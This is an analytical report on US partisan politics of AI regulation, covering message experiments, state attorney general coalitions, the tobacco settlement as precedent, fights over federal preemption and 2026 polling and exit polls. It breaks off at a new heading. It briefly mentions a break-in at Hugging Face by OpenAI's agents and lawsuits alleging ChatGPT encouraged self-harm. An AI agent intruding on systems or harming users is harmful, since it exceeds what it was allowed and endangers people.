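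Learning that a political opponent agrees with them may make people's feelings about the parties slightly less polarized. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that claimed to support one party. When it claimed to support the party the participant opposed but agreed with the participant on the issue, the gap between the participant's feelings toward the two parties shrank by about 11 percent. This effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later. Unexpected allies may make a coalition more comfortable, but participants' own views on the issue did not change, so the experiment gives no reason to think such allies change people's minds about an issue.

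### The arguments about AI

Politicians and commentators on both sides already use six main arguments for limits on AI.

| Argument | A speaker on the right | A speaker on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | Josh Hawley, who wants to ban AI companions for minors | Richard Blumenthal, his co-sponsor |
| Human dignity | Hawley, who says the wish to transcend human nature through technology conflicts with American ideals | Bernie Sanders, who asks what happens to young people who turn to AI for friendship |
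| Work | Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who warns that AI will eliminate entry-level office jobs | Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who wants companies to report layoffs caused by AI |
| National security | Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who wants American buyers to get advanced chips before Chinese ones | Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, who backed his bill |
| Human control | Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, who signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now | Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, who signed it too |
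| Concentrated power | Ron DeSantis, who called overriding state AI laws a subsidy to big technology companies | Sanders, who says a few billionaires are shaping AI for their own benefit |

Of these, the Future of Life Institute statement that Beck and Rice signed comes closest to a single shared argument about catastrophic risk. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, and asks for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Signers did not have to agree on why losing control would be wrong. A religious conservative could object to machines taking a place that belongs to people, and a secular liberal could fear that people would die.

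The argument from human dignity has both religious and secular versions. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, which connects a religious argument to one that unions make. But dignity is also a term in the abortion debate. If a speaker linked AI to abortion, liberal allies might wonder what else a law based on dignity would cover, as LGBTQ groups did about the scope of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

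National security is the least dependable of the six arguments, because both sides can use it. Banks and Warren used competition with China to argue for controls on chip sales. Technology companies use the same competition to argue against domestic safety rules, which they say would let China catch up. People who worry about competition with China still have to decide whether the danger is moving too slowly or building something that nobody can control.

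### What tests of AI messages have found

Reframing may be less necessary on AI than on climate, because conservative and liberal voters start with more similar views. In a poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue.

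Few published tests compare moral arguments about AI risk and report the results by American party. Most academic studies measure something slightly different. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Americans also preferred government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

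Left-wing and right-wing participants made similar choices, but the comparison seems to combine all seven countries, so it could hide a difference among Americans. The experiment also measured policy preferences, and a person may want safety first without being open to any particular argument for it. Ward and colleagues did test messages, but they compared stories about individual victims with statistics rather than one moral value with another.

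Advocates and think tanks have tested messages more directly:

- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found the most promise in risks to jobs and children. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives.
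- Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes a poll that showed American voters quotations about AI from prominent people without naming them. In the same poll, 36 percent called AI "a big threat" and another 35 percent called it "concerning".
- AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that favours regulation, offered voters a choice between policies. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent.

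Engagious is the most useful of these sources for comparing conservatives with liberals, though its focus groups can't provide percentages for either side. It concluded that the same sequence of arguments worked with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The sequence began with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophes. This order partly answers Trippenbach's objection, because listeners heard about things closer to home before they heard about catastrophe.

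Someone persuaded by the first step may support rules on chatbots for children but nothing further, and none of these tests checks for that. To find out whether the later steps add anything, researchers could randomly assign some people to see only the first step and others to see the full sequence, then ask everyone about a specific law on the most powerful systems, and ask again a month later.

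### Can an argument outweigh a party leader?

The main objection to all of this research is that voters take their positions from party leaders, so the choice of argument hardly matters once a leader has spoken. There is good evidence that voters follow their party. For example, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites Hill and Huber (2019), who found that people who learn how each party voted in Congress move towards their own party's position.

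Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether knowing a leader's position also stops people from listening to arguments. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden, asking each about five of 24 issues. Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. For example, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of these voters were also told that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

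The party leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument moved them by about the same amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. If an argument for mandatory safety tests raised Republican support by 4 points and Trump's opposition lowered it by 7, Republicans who heard both would end up 3 points below where they started, while those who heard only from Trump would end up 7 points below. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and found that the result held up.

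The experiment gave arguments an advantage they lack in politics, because it showed one to everyone in the relevant groups. Outside the experiment, a Republican who trusts Trump may never come across the case against Trump's position, and may hear that position defended many times by commentators he likes. The megastudy provides no evidence that campaigners can easily replace a missing leader with a list of bipartisan supporters. One of its 17 messages stressed that leaders of both parties backed climate action, and it did not produce the largest gain on any of the main measures, though by then most Americans already knew which party cared more about climate change.

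Republican voters still get conflicting signals on AI. Trump's White House wants to override state AI laws, while Hawley and DeSantis have opposed doing so. Campaigners who argue for protecting children have prominent Republicans on their side, but those who argue that states should regulate the most powerful AI systems have to persuade many Republicans to disagree with their president's stated position.

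## Why do states and attorneys general act together across party lines?

Republican attorneys general already defy a president of their own party in lawsuits against companies. In 2026 the Trump administration settled an antitrust suit against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in the first days of the trial. Six Republican-led states also dropped out, but 33 states and the District of Columbia carried on, and a jury found that Ticketmaster was a monopoly that had harmed consumers. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach, a strong Trump supporter, stayed in the case and called the federal deal a "weak settlement", according to States Newsroom's *State AGs expand consumer work as prices rise* (2026).

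### How a multistate action works

In a multistate action, two or more attorneys general investigate or sue a company together. A small committee of states usually runs the case, demanding documents from the company and negotiating with its lawyers. The other states contribute staff or follow the committee's lead, so an office with few consumer protection lawyers can help pursue a company it could not afford to sue alone.

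If negotiations fail, the states may file a joint complaint in federal court or sue separately in their own courts. Settlements are usually separate too. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), when 40 attorneys general settle with a company, they sign 40 agreements. The terms are much the same in each, and the company resolves dozens of cases at once.

Every attorney general who joins a multistate settlement gets something from it. After a data breach at the credit agency Equifax affected nearly 150 million people, 50 attorneys general won $425 million for consumers and $175 million for the states, according to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*. The states' share averages $3.5 million per office. Each attorney general could also announce the settlement at home as a personal success, which matters to elected officials who may want higher office. Richard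 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who sponsored the GUARD Act on chatbots, were both attorneys general before they became senators.

An attorney general who stays out of a multistate case gets no money and no credit, regardless of party. In 2019 Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, reviewed nearly 20 years of multistate cases and found 172 with at least 40 states. Each party held about half the offices, so all 172 coalitions must have been bipartisan. But these cases produced only $20 billion of the $105 billion in penalties, so most of the money came from cases with fewer states.

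### The 1998 tobacco settlement

In May 1994 Mississippi's Democratic attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Smokers who sued on their own had nearly always lost, because the companies could argue that they had chosen to smoke. The companies couldn't say that of the state, which had paid for smokers' treatment through Medicaid. Mississippi's Republican governor, Kirk Fordice, went to court to stop the suit and failed. Minnesota sued that August and added claims of consumer fraud and a conspiracy to suppress research. By the summer of 1997, 40 states had sued, according to Hering (2018), in *Tobacco*.

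That June the states and the companies agreed on a deal that needed an act of Congress. The companies would pay $368 billion over 25 years, and in return nobody could bring class actions against them or win punitive damages for their past conduct. Congress wrote a harsher version that raised the payments to $516 billion and removed the legal protection, but failed to pass it. The states and the companies then negotiated a settlement that needed no vote in Congress.

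On November 23, 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories settled with the four largest companies. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. The main terms were:

- The companies make annual payments for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. They had paid more than $126 billion by 2018.
- Each state gets a fixed percentage, based roughly on its number of Medicaid recipients, and may spend the money on anything.
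- The companies may not aim advertising at young people, use cartoons, put up billboards or pay to have cigarettes shown in films.
- They had to publish the internal documents produced in the lawsuits, close their trade group, the Tobacco Institute, and stop opposing laws that keep cigarettes from minors.
- The states gave up past and future claims for the cost of smoking-related illness.

Small companies that hadn't signed the contract could have undercut the ones that had. The states therefore passed laws requiring the non-signers to set aside a sum for each cigarette similar to what the signers paid, and to keep it in an account for 25 years in case a state sued them. Together, the contract and these laws did much of what a federal law would have done.

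Every signatory got money, which helps explain why the coalition became so broad. North Carolina, which grew tobacco and had never sued, got a share. So did Alabama, whose Republican attorney general, Bill Pryor, had criticised the suits. In 1999 Pryor helped found the Republican Attorneys General Association, partly to resist more suits of this kind.

The share of high school students who smoked regularly fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2019, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The settlement probably contributed by raising prices and restricting marketing, but higher taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes did too. States spent much of the money on things other than reducing smoking, which is why the later opioid settlements restricted how states could spend the money.

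### Suits against companies and suits against Washington

Attorneys general used to cooperate across party lines on most issues. Lemos and Quinn studied the briefs that states filed in Supreme Court cases between 1979 and 2013. For the first 20 years, the attorneys general who signed a brief together looked like a random sample of those in office. Joint briefs whose signers all belonged to the same party became the majority only towards the end of the period.

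Suits against the federal government have changed most. Republican attorneys general brought 46 multistate suits against the Obama administration in eight years, while Democrats brought 35 against the federal government in 2017 alone, according to figures from the political scientist Paul Nolette in Ballotpedia's *Multistate lawsuits against the federal government during the Trump administration, 2017-2021*. By July 2026 Democrats had filed more than 100 suits against the second Trump administration. In the same period, a bipartisan group of 46 states settled with Block, the owner of Cash App, for $45 million.

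In *Change and Continuity in the Role of State Attorneys General*, Nolette and Provost (2018) use environmental suits as their example of conflict and the opioid cases as their example of cooperation. The incentives differ. A suit against the president's policy usually brings a state no penalty money and pleases one party's voters while angering the other's, whereas a suit against a company that cheated its customers can bring in money and offends few voters. But the climate suits against oil companies showed that a corporate defendant doesn't guarantee a bipartisan coalition.

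AI produces both kinds of dispute. A case against a chatbot company looks like ordinary consumer protection, but a fight over preemption sets a state against the White House.

### What attorneys general have signed on AI

The table counts the states and the District of Columbia but not the territories. The 2025 letter to Congress had 40 signatories, and the letter to AI companies had 44. Democrats held only 22 state attorney general offices that year, so even if all of them signed, along with the District and all five territories, at least 12 signatories of the first letter and 16 of the second must have been Republicans.

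| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | at most 23 | at least 12 |
| Letter to AI companies about chatbots and children, August 2025 | at most 23 | at least 16 |
| Filing against preemption of state AI laws by a federal agency, December 2025 | 21 | 2 |
| Letter against the House's KIDS Act, May 2026 | 24 | 19 |
| Letter asking Congress to regulate advanced AI, September 2026 | 24 | 1 |
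| Suits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, October 2026 | 1 | 7 |

The December filing went to the Federal Communications Commission, which had asked whether it should override state AI laws that hindered telecoms networks. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) names Tennessee and Utah as the only states with Republican signatories. The signatories sent the filing a week after Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. His position may have deterred other Republicans, and the technical subject may have deterred some too.

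Five months later, 19 of the 27 Republican state attorneys general signed a letter against the KIDS Act, even though House Republicans had written the bill. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Joins Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Federal Legislation* lists all the signatories. The attorneys general objected that the bill would override state laws protecting children, including laws on chatbots. Many Republicans will therefore oppose preemption when it threatens state laws that protect children.

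In the September letter, which concerned more powerful systems, the attorneys general cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents and continued state authority, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Raoul's office called the coalition bipartisan, but ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026) lists only one Republican from a state, Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond. The letter also cited Dario Amodei's call to slow down AI development, which Trump opposes. A Republican who worried about the break-in would have had to sign a request for new federal regulation that Trump had rejected.

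Signing a letter takes little effort, so lawsuits are better evidence of commitment. On October 14, 2026, Arizona's Democratic attorney general and seven Republicans sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They say ChatGPT encouraged young users to harm themselves and helped people plan violence. These claims have not gone to trial. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that one demand would stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. None of the seven Republicans had signed the September letter, yet they asked courts for a stricter limit on advanced AI than any the letter is known to have proposed. They may have found this easier because the case was about children and used their own states' laws.

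The same day, a coalition of attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's parent company, asking for protection of children's data and chats in any sale. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) counts 40 attorneys general in the coalition. A local list in WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) includes only 23 states, 10 of which have Republican attorneys general.

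### The fight over preemption

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Not all 99 senators opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it, voted to remove it once he saw that he would lose.

House Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, using the annual defence bill, and Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson, opposed the idea. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights" (Fox News, *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*), and the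 House leaders gave up the attempt.

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress had used a similar condition on highway money to raise the drinking age, but this condition came from the president, after the Senate had refused that summer to restrict the states on AI.

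The White House asked Congress on March 20, 2026, for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress did not pass one. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws where the two conflict. It cited Colorado's AI Act as an example, though Colorado had replaced that act in May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

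The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, is narrower. It would cover only companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews. States could not add "new substantive obligations" for developers in those areas. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would replace the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

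On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. For example, if the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 3 days but could not allow 30.

Other comparisons would be harder. One law might require an audit every six months, and another a yearly audit by a more independent auditor. Somebody would have to decide which is more protective, and Trahan had not yet published the text that might specify who. A floor would also leave companies with different rules in different states, which the industry wanted preemption to end.

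### State laws by party control

| State | Party in control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | A 2025 law makes developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York | Democratic | The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Democratic | A 2026 law adds independent audits |
| Colorado | Democratic | The state replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one |
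| Utah | Republican | The sponsor withdrew a bill on safety plans after the White House objected |
| Texas | Republican | A 2025 law bans AI that its makers intend to encourage self-harm or crime |
| Florida | Republican | The state House blocked the governor's bill on chatbots |

Colorado's retreat from its 2024 AI law followed pressure for a weaker law from the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, as well as court challenges by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The replacement requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about a job, home or loan.

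The Utah bill was much like the California and New York laws. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, used to work at Google. The White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill never came to a vote, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*. In Florida, the Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge of AI. Perez had quarrelled with Governor Ron DeSantis over other matters, so Trump's wishes may not have been his only reason.

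In Illinois, by contrast, nearly every Republican legislator voted for the audit law. But Democrats had enough votes to pass it alone, so the White House had little reason to lobby Republicans. In Utah, where Republican votes would have decided the outcome, the White House's pressure worked.

Laws on chatbots and children have not divided states by party in this way. In 2026, Republican-controlled Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed such laws, as did Democratic-controlled Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon.

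### How far can state action go?

The main political advantage of state action is that it gives Republicans a conservative reason, states' rights, to support rules that their national party resists. Reagan's administration initially invoked states' rights against a national drinking age, and the principle now helps protect state AI laws from a Republican White House. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, generally dislikes a patchwork of state rules, but she told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* that states must keep the power to act until there is strong federal legislation.

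Republicans may not stick to this principle for long. Each party tends to value state power more when the other party controls Washington, as the lawsuits against Obama and Trump show. The midterms may also give Democrats less reason to cooperate. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. If they kept the offices they already had, they will hold 28 of the 50. That makes it easier for them to build a large coalition without Republicans, though NAAG endorses a policy only when at least 36 attorneys general, including members of both parties, approve.

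Different state rules also cost companies money. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, points to states that require websites to check users' ages while other rules limit the personal data they may collect to do it. He said small firms may find it cheaper to leave a state than to comply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The cost argument is weaker for laws on the most advanced models, because those laws apply to a few very large companies.

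State law is least suited to catastrophic risk. The tobacco settlement came decades after cigarettes began killing people, and it worked by making companies pay. No payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population. Laws like California's are meant to prevent such harm, and a company that writes a safety plan for California will probably use it everywhere. But a state can't negotiate with other countries, and it has little access to the classified intelligence that might show how dangerous a model is.

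Fiefia plans to bring his bill back, but he too thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over children's safety, fraud and deepfakes. If Congress divided authority that way, states would keep the issues their attorneys general cooperate on best, and action on catastrophic risk would depend on agreement in Washington.

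## How far apart are Republicans and Democrats on AI risk?

Congress is more likely to act on catastrophic AI risk if voters of both parties want it to. Republicans and Democrats share many worries about AI, but since 2023 Democrats have become more worried and Republicans less so. Officials seem further apart than voters on the most powerful AI systems, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

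### Democrats become the more worried party

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
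|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | About equal |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then it has risen 10 points among Democrats and fallen 10 points among Republicans.

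Most of this change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. The share rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026 among liberal Democrats, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. The rest of each party did not change significantly. This resembles what Zaller's model predicts when leaders divide, if people with strong political views also follow politics closely. But Pew sorted people by ideology, not by how closely they follow politics. Republican concern had also started to fall in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

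Few Republicans have become enthusiastic about AI. The share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2026. The share who were equally excited and concerned rose from 31 to 40 percent, so the typical change was from worry to ambivalence.

Fear for jobs may explain part of the Democratic rise. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026. The Republican share barely changed, going from 70 to 68 percent.

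Answers to some questions seem to depend on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

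Distrust of AI companies has also begun to divide by party. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats doubted that companies would use AI responsibly. In 2026, 53 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats did, still a majority of each party.

### The gap depends on the question

Polls from autumn 2026 show the parties agreeing on some questions about AI risk and differing on others. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. But 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans, a gap of 22 points.

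ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk both of AI hacking secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. Republicans and Democrats were much further apart on the risk of economic inequality. A minority of each party saw a high risk of human extinction.

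Politico commissioned a third poll from Public First, a London research firm (not the American campaign network of the same name). The poll surveyed 2,064 adults in mid-September and grouped them by how they had voted in the 2024 presidential election. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative news site The Blaze, reports the results.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
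| AI brings a high risk of more economic inequality | ABC | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI development should pause | Politico, by 2024 vote | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI brings a high risk that people can't make decisions without it | ABC | 68% | 55% | 13 |
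| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, by 2024 vote | 17% | 17% | 0 |

The largest gap is on inequality, which divided the parties long before AI. Human control divides them much less, perhaps because the question names a goal that nobody campaigns against. Asking whether AI is moving too fast is closer to asking whether someone should slow it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In the same survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the government should make economic growth and competition with other countries high priorities.

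Despite the 22-point gap, a majority of Republicans agree with most Democrats. The politics would be very different if the same gap put the two parties' majorities on opposite sides, with 61 percent support in one party and 39 percent in the other. The parties are less aligned on the pause. Trump's voters favoured it by only 44 percent to 40, with the rest unsure, while Democratic voters favoured it by 58 to 28. If Trump spoke firmly against it, more of his voters could end up opposing the pause than supporting it.

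The ABC and Politico figures on extinction differ mostly for Republicans. In Politico's poll, 43 percent on the left and 34 percent on the right either saw a "significant" risk or answered "almost certainly." In ABC's poll, 40 percent on the left and 24 percent on the right saw a "high" risk. The 10-point difference on the right doesn't show that Republican opinion changed between September and October, because the polls had different answer choices and people who voted for Trump are not quite the same group as people who call themselves Republicans.

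Both polls also found fear of extinction on the right as well as the left. In Politico's poll, 61 percent of the right and 72 percent of the left thought AI posed at least a "moderate" risk of destroying humanity. It is hard to know how seriously people hold this belief. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably want it stopped, yet about a quarter of the left and two-fifths of the right wanted development to continue.

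### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In April 2026, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle it better. Democrats got 51 percent and Republicans 46 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Independents preferred the Democrats by 54 to 46, and 13 percent of Republicans also chose the Democrats.

Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, probably because of how the question was worded. When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer in September, 39 percent chose it, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Many who favoured one party in the April poll may have had only a slight preference, or may have named the party they usually vote for.

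Trump's poor rating on AI had not helped the Democrats much by then. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of the issue, nearly three times the share who trusted the Democrats more. Dissatisfaction with Trump could still give Democrats what Petrocik called a "lease" on the issue, particularly now that they will control Congress and voters can judge what they do with it.

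Democrats may already have an advantage on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that they led by 21 points on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the result, published the poll, which Hart Research conducted. These voters had also just seen months of Democratic attacks on data centres. A voter who prefers the Democrats on electricity bills and water use might have no view on which party would better prevent a loss of control over AI.

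### What the exit polls measured

Exit polls from the 2026 midterms reportedly found that 56 percent of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that this group chose Democrats for the House by 65 percent to 33. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also cites NBC's exit polls as showing that a majority of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) puts the share at over half.

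Some of these reports are not independent, because news organisations share surveys. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) describes the AP Voter Poll, which the firm SSRS conducted for several news organisations between October 19 and November 3, with about 79,500 respondents. CNN's exit poll has the same dates and margin of error, so it appears to be the same survey. CBS describes interviews at polling places, which suggests a separate survey, and NBC could have used either. Pollsters also adjust their results as officials count more votes, so figures from the same survey can differ slightly depending on when they were published.

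A larger apparent conflict, between NBC's own numbers, comes from how the questions were asked. In its October poll, which allowed only one answer, 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. The exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial or major, so a woman who voted mainly because of grocery prices could also call data centres a major factor. The 3 percent is therefore the better guide to how many people put the issue first, and the exit poll's 56 percent is the better guide to how many cared about it at all.

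The national result makes it possible to work out how everyone else voted. Democrats won 56 percent of House votes and Republicans 42 percent, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). The voters who cared about data centres supplied 0.56 × 0.65, or 36.4 percent of all votes, to the Democrats. The remaining Democratic votes must have come from the other 44 percent of the electorate:

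(0.56 − 0.56 × 0.65) / 0.44 = 0.445

So about 45 percent of the other voters chose Democrats and, by the same calculation, about 53 percent chose Republicans. Rounding in the exit poll could move the Democratic figure by about a point. Using the slightly more precise provisional share of 56.1 percent from King's *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (2026) changes almost nothing. Later counts are also unlikely to matter, since *Democrats' National Lead Keeps Growing* (Political Wire, 2026) put the lead at 14.2 points in early December.

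People who gave data centres little or no weight therefore seem to have voted Republican by about 9 points, in an election that Democrats won by 14. This difference does not by itself show that AI won the election for the Democrats.

### Why this doesn't show that AI changed votes

The same figures imply that about 65 percent of Democratic voters and 44 percent of Republican voters called AI data centres crucial or major. This gap could arise without the issue changing any votes, if people who already intended to vote Democratic were more likely to dislike data centres. Democrats were already more opposed in August, when a survey of 1,000 adults found that 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by the researchers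 who ran the survey.

People may also oppose "AI data centres" because of the buildings rather than the AI. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the effect on their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Most of the 56 percent in the exit poll may have been thinking of noise or bills, so the result is very weak evidence of how many were thinking of catastrophic risk.

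Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump and reports that most voters objected to his tariffs and to military action against Iran. In the AP Voter Poll, 44 percent said they had used their House vote to express opposition to him. Because Democrats won 56 percent overall, most large groups of worried voters were likely to lean their way. CBS's finding that most opponents of local data centres backed Democrats is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

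The researchers behind the August survey make a more careful case that the issue helped Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after they took account of party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the opponents were just Democrats. It doesn't rule out the possibility that some people disliked Trump first and turned against data centres because he praised them, which is the kind of order Lenz found in his repeated interviews. (Trump had said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without data centres.)

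The evidence is mixed on whether opposing data centres helped Democrats in the midterms. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. But Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason's explanation is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so the advertisements no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have relied on the issue most where they were already likely to struggle.

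A better test would compare the swing between 2024 and 2026 in similar counties with and without a proposed data centre. This could show whether data centres changed how people voted, but not whether concern about AI risk did. Exit pollsters would have to ask about AI safety separately to learn that.

Republican voters' behaviour is more informative about partisan capture. CBS found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Opposing data centres had not become a sign of being a Democrat, even after many Democrats campaigned on it. The result also gives little reason to expect the issue alone to move Republicans to another party's candidates.

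### Voters and their leaders

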